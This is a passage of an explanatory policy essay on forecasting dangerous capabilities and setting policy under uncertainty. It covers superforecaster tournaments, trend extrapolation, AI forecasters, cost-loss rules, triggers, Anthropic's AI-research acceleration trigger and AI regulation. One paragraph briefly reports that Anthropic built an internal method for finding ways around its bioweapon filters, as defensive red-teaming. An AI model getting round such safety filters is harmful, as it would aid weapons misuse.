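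The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose views on long-term dangers to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and those views. This matters because the long-term views were far apart. In Williams's account of the biology results, the median biology expert gave a 1.01% chance that disease would drive humanity to extinction or close to it by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.012%, which is 84 times lower.

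Only seven biology experts answered that question in the final survey. The organizers had recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk, so these experts were probably more worried than most biologists. The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about specific dangers, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Either the experts were thinking of other dangers, or some people's overall estimates were inconsistent with their estimates for specific dangers.

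### Extending a trend

A trend rule is easy to apply to AI. Suppose AI can reliably finish tasks that take a person one hour, and a forecaster wants to know when it will manage 20-hour tasks. The number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{20}{1} \approx 4.3$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Going from one-hour to 20-hour tasks would take about 35 months at the first rate and about 20 at the second, so three months of new data moved the forecast date by more than a year. Anyone who extends a trend should therefore give a range of dates based on several plausible rates. They would also need separate evidence that a system able to do 20-hour tasks would be dangerous, since the trend only predicts when systems will be able to do them.

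The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* used a trend in test scores to predict when AI would match superforecasters, and the prediction turned out well. The scores came from the institute's ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems estimate the chances of future events. The best models' Brier score had improved by 0.015 in a year and was still 0.017 behind the superforecasters' score. Extending that trend gave a date of November 2026 for AI to catch up, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July 2026, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' score.

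Forecasts based on judgment gave later dates than the trend line. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment. Beating superforecasters is harder than matching them, so those forecasts have not failed, but the trend line looks more accurate so far.

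Older studies also found computing easier to forecast than other technology. Richard Albright checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found those about handling information more accurate than those about physical effects. Shannon Fye and colleagues found that quantitative forecasts, such as trend lines, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and that accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future.

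J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used cost records for 53 technologies to make the forecasts that a trend line would have given at each point, then measured the errors. From these they worked out how much uncertainty a forecaster should put around a trend at different horizons. A warning about cheap DNA synthesis could have included an uncertainty range calculated this way.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score easily. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which is easy to score and was about 4% too high. It also includes a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. This one is harder to score because nobody specified whether 0.8 gigabits per second would count, or whether a speed reached only in a test would.

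### Panels and prediction markets

Two tournaments give Delphi panels some indirect support. The 2022 tournament worked much like a Delphi panel, with several rounds of answers, and in IARPA's tournament people forecast better when they could learn from each other than when they worked alone. But few panel forecasts of dangerous capabilities appear to have been scored for accuracy, and a panel can agree closely just because its members share a mistaken assumption.

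In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews research in which markets often matched or beat polls of forecasters on the same questions. In Tetlock's project, teams and markets improved accuracy about equally.

Prediction markets are less suited to unlikely dangers that may be years away. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within ten years, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 3 cents. A trader can buy the opposite contract for 97 cents and will probably collect $1 a decade later. The profit is about 0.3% a year, much less than a savings account normally pays, so few traders would bother. Unless the exchange pays interest, the price can stay three times too high.

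Scott Alexander complains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that traders also profit from rules that don't match the ordinary meaning of the question. Vaguer events give them more opportunity to do this.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live tournament than answering 50% every time. A year later, a combination of twelve models was about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people over three months, according to the history in *Foresight Arena* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

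The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, on different questions, so *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with AI by using a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable over time.

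Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected to the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, which isn't how they normally work. It also suspected AI systems of copying market prices. An institute report had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

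Both people and machines struggle to beat a forecast copied from a market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that 442 did worse on market questions than the price they had been given. None clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Without that allowance, about 26 of the 527 would seem to succeed if each had a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. Few questions about dangerous capabilities have an active market, so forecasters usually have no price to copy.

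The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. A negative score means the professionals won, and zero is a tie. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus put its score at −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the summer contest, it scored −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

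The professionals' remaining lead is too small to distinguish from luck. In the individual ranking, they took the top nine places in the spring but only the top four in the summer. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals led by a large margin every quarter, but the 2026 results have made that claim out of date.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes changing his mind. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. A year later he thought it was close, mainly because it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He also says that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability, as people do.

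AI systems may change forecasting more by making it faster and cheaper than by making it more accurate. Alexander asked one system for the chance that Americans would have half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for $8. Another system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. All three could still be wrong, especially if they relied on the same articles, and nobody will know for more than a decade.

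Almost all the scored questions resolve within months. In the Metaculus spring contest, for example, the last events were in May. Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

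### Questions that begin with "if"

Governments usually want to know how a policy would change a risk. A conditional question is about the chance of one event if another happens, such as a biological attack if the law requires DNA companies to screen orders. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people he spoke to at the institute expect gradual improvement and are working on a better test.

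Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead. Take an invented case in which the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 2% chance of an attack, or safe, with a 0.2% chance. Screening halves the risk in either world. The government can partly tell which world it is in, so it requires screening 90% of the time in the dangerous world and 10% of the time in the safe one. The chance of an attack is then

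$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 0.1\% = 0.91\%$$

if the government acts, and

$$0.1 \times 2\% + 0.9 \times 0.2\% = 0.38\%$$

if it doesn't. Attacks are more than twice as likely with screening as without it, although screening halves the risk. A minister who read only the two forecasts would conclude that screening causes attacks.

The same problem may explain part of the forecast that a large human-caused epidemic would become five times as likely if AI matched a top team of virologists. Participants may have estimated the risk in a world where AI was improving surprisingly fast at everything, rather than the effect of that one skill alone.

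Forecasters can reduce the problem by holding other facts fixed. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but not for an AI system. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI can separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do in the real world.

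### Choosing a method

The table matches common kinds of question to the method with the best evidence behind it.

| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Will a familiar kind of political or economic event happen within months? | The median of proven forecasters, or a leading AI system | Little evidence beyond a year or two |
| When will a price or test score reach a certain level? | A trend line with a range of rates | The rate can change, and the level may not mark a real danger |
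| Which countries will build nuclear weapons in the next few decades? | Specialists | The evidence is one small study |
| Will a new AI system let novices do laboratory work? | A trial with novices | It shows only what the AI models of that time could do |
| How would a policy change a risk? | Conditional forecasts that hold other facts fixed | Nobody has a good scored record |
| How likely is a catastrophe that has never happened? | Separate estimates for each step toward it | Nobody can score the total |

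A trial is a measurement rather than a forecast, but its result can replace widely varying guesses. The novice trial corrected forecasters who had expected AI to help far more than it did. For most other questions, averaging several independent estimates is safer than relying on the most impressive expert.

### Why rare events defeat scoring

Suppose the true yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and a forecaster says 0.1%. This mistake worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by $(0.01-0.001)^2$, or 0.000081. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% worsens it by 0.01, over 120 times as much. A government would care far more about the first mistake, because it makes a serious danger look a tenth as large as it is.

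Even if a catastrophe happened, the Brier score would barely distinguish a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance from one who had given it 0.1%. They would score 0.980 and 0.998, where lower is better. The likelihood ratio distinguishes them more clearly, favoring the 1% forecast by ten to one. But an evaluator has to wait for an event, and at 1% a year it takes about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

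A base rate is also hard to find for something that has never happened. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters disagreed about whether to count attempted biological attacks or only successful ones. Most counted only events that would have met the question's exact conditions, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons. The true chance isn't zero, so they had to rely on judgment rather than the record to decide how far to raise their estimates.

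Forecasting is much easier when past events provide a base rate to start from, as they do for natural pandemics. Teams most often put the annual base rate of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%. Several noted that this implies a chance of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100. The teams disagreed about which centuries to include, and most thought that modern medicine had lowered the risk.

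The tournament's organizers have a way to score events whose cause remains disputed, such as COVID-19. For each outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people, a panel of experts will estimate the chance that it came from a laboratory. If the panel says 30%, the outbreak counts as 0.3 of a laboratory leak. Rees and Pinker could have settled their bet with a similar rule, making the payout proportional to the panel's estimate, though the result would depend on who sat on the panel.

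Another approach is to look for earlier signs on which the two sides disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views of AI. The worried group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. The answers can show which group better understands the next few years, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to assume the same group is right about the rest of the century.

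## How policy can act on uncertain warnings

Officials often have to respond to a warning before anyone can give them a reliable probability. For many decisions, they only need to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold, which depends on what a measure costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for decisions such as whether to salt the roads before a possible frost. It is worth acting if

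$$p \times A > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm, $A$ is the loss that the measure would avert if the harm came, and $C$ is the cost of the measure. The break-even probability is therefore $C/A$. A measure that costs $1 million and would avert $100 million of damage is worth buying if the harm is more than 1% likely.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains one of the few estimates of $p$ for AI and biological weapons. It covers only attackers who work alone or in very small groups. Righetti puts the chance that one of them starts an epidemic at 0.15% a year. That chance would rise to about 1% if AI enabled another tenth of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus and helped attackers plan, and nobody took further precautions. The increase would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly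 $100 billion. Dividing $100 billion by the added 0.85 percentage points gives a loss of about $12 trillion per epidemic.

The table applies the rule to an epidemic that would cost $10 trillion. The costs and effects of the three measures are invented.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss averted if the epidemic comes | Break-even probability | Expected benefit at 0.1% a year | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
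| Screening all DNA orders | $0.2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.02% | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Vaccine factories on standby | $5 billion | $2 trillion | 0.25% | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| A one-year halt to new AI models | $300 billion | $5 trillion | 6% | $5 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |

At 1% a year, screening and the factories are worth their cost, but the halt is not. If the probability is ten times lower, only screening is worth its cost, and if it is ten times higher, all three are. Two officials should therefore agree about screening even if their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

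Real estimates are about this uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.6%, with a range from 0.1% to 3.3%. The break-even point for screening is below both ranges, so even a very rough estimate is enough to justify it. The break-even point for the halt is inside Righetti's range but above the reviewers', so the case for it depends on which estimates an official believes.

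The rule needs two adjustments. A measure aimed only at AI can't remove the risk that existed without AI, so an official should judge it by the added 0.85 percentage points, not the full 1%. Many people would also pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they insure a house, and that willingness lowers the break-even probability.

### Waiting, and how long a defense takes

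A government can often wait and learn more, but the basic rule leaves out that option. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion a year and would avert a $1 trillion loss. The yearly risk of that loss is equally likely to be 2% or 0.05%. The average is 1.025%, so the expected benefit is $10.25 billion a year, and under the rule the government should act. Over ten years it would gain $2.5 billion on average, after costs.

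Suppose that a one-year trial would show which risk is the true one. The government could wait for the result and act only if the risk is 2%. It would then have a 50% chance of gaining $10 billion a year for nine years, which is an average gain of $45 billion. That is 18 times the average gain from committing to the measure for the whole decade.

A government would do slightly better by starting the measure at once and canceling it if the trial was reassuring than by waiting for the result. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a measure is hard to undo, as many laws and factories are.

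This example assumes that the trial gives a clear answer and that the defense works as soon as the government orders it, but neither is usually true. The 2025 trial with novices tested AI models that were out of date by the time the results came out, and most defenses take time to build.

If a vaccine factory takes four years to build, and experts give a capability a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five, a government that plans for the median date will start building next year. The capability then has a 50% chance of arriving before the factory opens, and a 10% chance of arriving at least three years before. The government should plan around the earliest date by which it must be prepared, rather than the median date.

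In computer security, attackers have become much faster than defenders. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a briefing by the think tank IAPS, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and a working attack on it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. But in a 2024 survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed security fixes at least once a month. Even with monthly updates, a fix waits about two weeks on average, and no warning issued after a flaw becomes public can make up for that delay.

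Laws take even longer. The American rules on DNA orders will take full effect 29 months after the president ordered them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

### Precaution, patience, flexibility and triggers

Acting before there is proof makes the most sense when the harm would be enormous and permanent and the precaution can be reversed. Banning federal funding for mirror life is a good candidate, because nobody has made any yet and the ban probably disrupts little existing work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precautions create their own dangers, so a rule of always taking precautions would forbid almost everything, including the precautions themselves. The pause on gain-of-function research could have delayed a useful vaccine, and the invasion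 of Iraq was partly a precaution against weapons that did not exist. An official who uses the cost-loss rule must include such harms in $C$.

Waiting for evidence works well when the evidence will come soon and the early harms will be small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on major AI risks, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. This could happen with hacking, where attackers often start with weak targets. Assuming the same of a new virus is dangerous, because the first clear proof may be a pandemic. Even a disaster may not settle the argument, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows.

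Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that long-range predictions about security will usually be wrong, however good they look, so planners should rely on them less and prepare for them to fail. The Pentagon, for example, designed armored vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Abrams tank burned too much fuel for places with few supply lines, and roadside bombs were a particular danger to armored personnel carriers. Detectors for biological attacks had a similar weakness. They could recognize a short list of known agents, while biotechnology was making it possible to alter those agents or create new ones.

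Danzig wanted the Pentagon to buy adaptable equipment, build more equipment for short-term use, keep several competing designs and shorten the time from idea to finished product. He also wanted it to postpone some decisions until late in a project, when planners know more. Under this approach, the vaccine factories would be able to switch products, and planners would choose the vaccine once doctors had identified the disease.

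Robust decision-making, which RAND Corporation researchers developed, is a more systematic version of the same idea. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. They can compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. Suppose the government can afford only one of the three measures in the table. The figures below are in billions of dollars a year.

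| Measure | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening all DNA orders | 0 | 5.2 | 100.2 | 100.2 |
| Vaccine factories on standby | 3.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A one-year halt to new AI models | 295.8 | 265 | 0 | 295.8 |

The factories are never far from the best choice, even though they lose money at 0.1%. They would also help in natural pandemics. If one comes about every 30 years and the factories avert $200 billion of damage each time, they save more than $6 billion a year on average and pay for themselves even if no terrorist ever attacks. But the method depends on which futures the analysts think of, and Danzig warned that planning for a range of scenarios would not prevent surprises.

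Measures that are useful whenever the capability arrives can be too weak for the worst case, as Mauroni thought American defenses against bioterrorism had become. A list of such measures can also grow to include everything an agency already wanted. IAPS responded to Claude Mythos Preview by recommending, among other things, a bureau of cyber statistics, grants for state and local governments, secure software standards and a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment. Most of these would have been reasonable before Mythos existed, so they are safe to recommend, but that gives little help in choosing among them.

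A trigger is an observable result, named in advance, that sets off an agreed policy response. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do when a test shows that it has arrived. A skeptic who thinks the result is twenty years away loses little by accepting the rule. But a trigger can fail if the test measures the wrong thing or if the people who set the trigger later change it.

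It also has to go off early enough. If a capability doubles every $d$ months, becomes dangerous at level $H$, and the response takes $T$ months, the trigger should be no higher than

$$H \times 2^{-T/d}$$

A trigger for action that is safe at the current rate of progress can look absurdly early when officials set it and still prove too late if progress speeds up. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do 40-hour hacking tasks, and the response takes a year. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, the response should start when AI can do five-hour tasks. If the doubling time then falls to two months, the response should have started when AI could do tasks of about 38 minutes.

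### How much evidence to demand

AI can improve faster than evidence of its risks accumulates. Measures based on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published in January 2025, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues thought two kinds of policy could ease it, namely measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears and rules that require developers to show a model is safe before releasing it.

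In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence should guide policy, but they think requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation mostly protects the status quo. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research into harms that scientists had already found. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for it may depend on the companies to volunteer it. Casper and colleagues therefore list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document and assess their models.

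This argument is a good answer to the demand for proof, but it mainly justifies rules about information. A requirement to report test results costs little and helps officials choose later measures. Someone who wants to halt AI development still needs evidence that the danger is large.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made almost the opposite complaint in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They considered three ways to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and found none reliable. No past event is similar enough to base an estimate on, and AI has no theory like the physics that lets astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. The third way is personal judgment, but a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued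 that a government needs reasons its citizens can accept before it restricts their freedom, and that a probability without a sound basis isn't such a reason.

A government that rejects a measure with a break-even probability of 0.02% is acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if it refuses to give a number. This is true even though Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how hard it is to score forecasts of rare events. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) defends explicit probabilities in foreign policy against the same kind of skepticism, arguing that analysts can form them coherently and that sound choices sometimes require them.

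The two sides disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, which would include many of the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues want. The main disagreement is over measures with large downsides, such as a long halt, where the decision depends on a risk estimate that nobody can defend.

### A trigger that went off

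Anthropic's safety policy includes a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research, which can be met in two ways, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as Anthropic would have expected in two. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

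The company meets the second condition if it either observes or *expects* a doubling. This makes sense because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research that caused it, so a company that waits to observe a doubling will respond late. In November 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that progress was faster, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of the report was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly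 crossed the threshold already, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

A policy that takes effect only when the pace of AI progress has doubled can stall if the estimates are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on METR's main benchmark was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which leaves unsettled whether the pace had doubled. A better trigger would name a probability, such as a 30% chance that the pace has doubled, so that uncertainty alone couldn't delay the response.

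On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. The two statements can both be true, because the first is about the company's future research and the second is about a single model. But Anthropic didn't specify how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had made METR leave out forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check whether the declaration was justified.

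Anthropic's response was also mild. It plans to record important AI development work, use AI to look for security threats, assess whether its models behave as intended and publish its findings, but not to stop development. In a February 2026 policy revision, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes that promise as the company's strongest safety commitment. The post accepts that the reasoning was sound and that nobody lied, but finds this more worrying because it suggests that any burdensome promise will be dropped when competitors don't share it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concluded from the company's securities filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

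Anthropic's later actions partly contradicted that reading. In late November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Neither step was in the plan tied to the trigger. These steps show that Anthropic will accept some delay for safety, but it can reverse them whenever it likes.

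One of Anthropic's smaller commitments is a better model for others because it had a deadline, a test and a stated level of confidence. On February 19, 2026, the company promised that by January 1, 2027, it would have an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. It said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on October 6, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

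### Turning promises into law

Dario Amodei accepts that such promises are not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

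1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test every frontier model, and the government could block its training or release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
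5. The law would limit how fast AI improves across the industry.

The waiting period might be 60 to 90 days. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, or 77 days, so 60 days might be too short for a similar review, and Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is certainly too short.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of testing, but businesses that make many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favors regulation but shares the worry about letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

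Amodei's proposal applies only to frontier models, and lawmakers can exempt small companies, so Sacks's objection is weaker against it than against a law that covered every model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires published safety plans only from companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This exemption may leave out some dangerous models, such as small ones that anyone can download and modify. Capture would be more serious if the companies chose the tests and thresholds themselves, which independent evaluators could help prevent.

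The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. The computing power used in training is easy to measure before a model is finished, but it is only a rough sign of danger, and better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it.

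American federal rules are much weaker. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, but VandeHei and Allen found that no new law had followed by December. The Democrats who will control Congress from January want one, but Stanton quotes a professor who expects President Trump to veto it. The federal government can still act without a trigger. In June it used its export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute also asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The June suspension didn't count because it came after the models' release.

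### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a mistaken warning includes the money spent on the response, the research that scientists don't do and the loss of trust in the next warning. Officials can often estimate the spending, but the value of the lost research is harder to estimate because nobody knows which of the suspended experiments would have led to a treatment.

A justified precaution will usually look like a false alarm. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen during ten years of spending on a defense. Screening that breaks even at a 0.02% annual chance of an attack would be worth its cost even if attacks came once in 5,000 years on average. Officials should state these odds when they announce a measure. Otherwise, people who expected an attack will conclude that the officials were wrong.

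Research on weather warnings gives some idea of how much false alarms reduce trust. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in places with different rates of false alarms. They estimated that rates one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference, were associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This fits the theory that people stop taking shelter after too many false alarms.

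The effect isn't universal. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned people in the Carolinas who had faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. Evacuations for the first proved unnecessary in some places, but this had little influence on whether people left for the second. People have more time to decide whether to evacuate for a hurricane than whether to shelter from a tornado, and they can consult several sources.

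In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads on advice that was sometimes wrong. Those who got more false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions. But reducing false alarms below the usual level barely helped, while adding the probability of frost to the advice improved both trust and decisions. This supports putting probabilities in warnings about dangerous capabilities, because people who hear "a 10% chance" have less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

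All these studies concern dangers that people have seen and warnings that are soon proved right or wrong. An official who hears warnings about engineered viruses for twenty years gets no such feedback, so the loss of trust could be larger or smaller than in these studies. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington is losing patience with AI executives, but that doesn't show that false warnings are the cause.

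The cost-loss rule can include lost trust. If each false alarm does damage worth $T$, the break-even probability rises from $C/A$ to

$$\frac{C+T}{A+T}$$

For the vaccine factories, a trust cost of $5 billion a year would raise the threshold from 0.25% to about 0.5%. For a cheap measure that few people notice, such as screening, the trust cost $T$ is probably close to zero. A government can therefore respond to many weak warnings if it does so quietly, and should save public alarms for the few warnings with good evidence.

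### Questions for anyone who says "a few years away"

1. Do you mean that the capability will exist, that a hostile person or government will have it, or that they will use it to do harm?
2. What is the probability by that date, and what is it for half that time and twice that time?
3. What result would show that you were wrong, and who should decide?
4. Which step is hardest today, and what evidence shows that it is getting easier?
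5. What have you predicted before, including the predictions that failed?
6. What do you gain if the government believes you, and who with the opposite interest has checked your reasoning?
7. How long would a defense take to build, and which parts would be worth having even if you are wrong?
8. What should we expect to see first, and what should we agree now to do when we see it?
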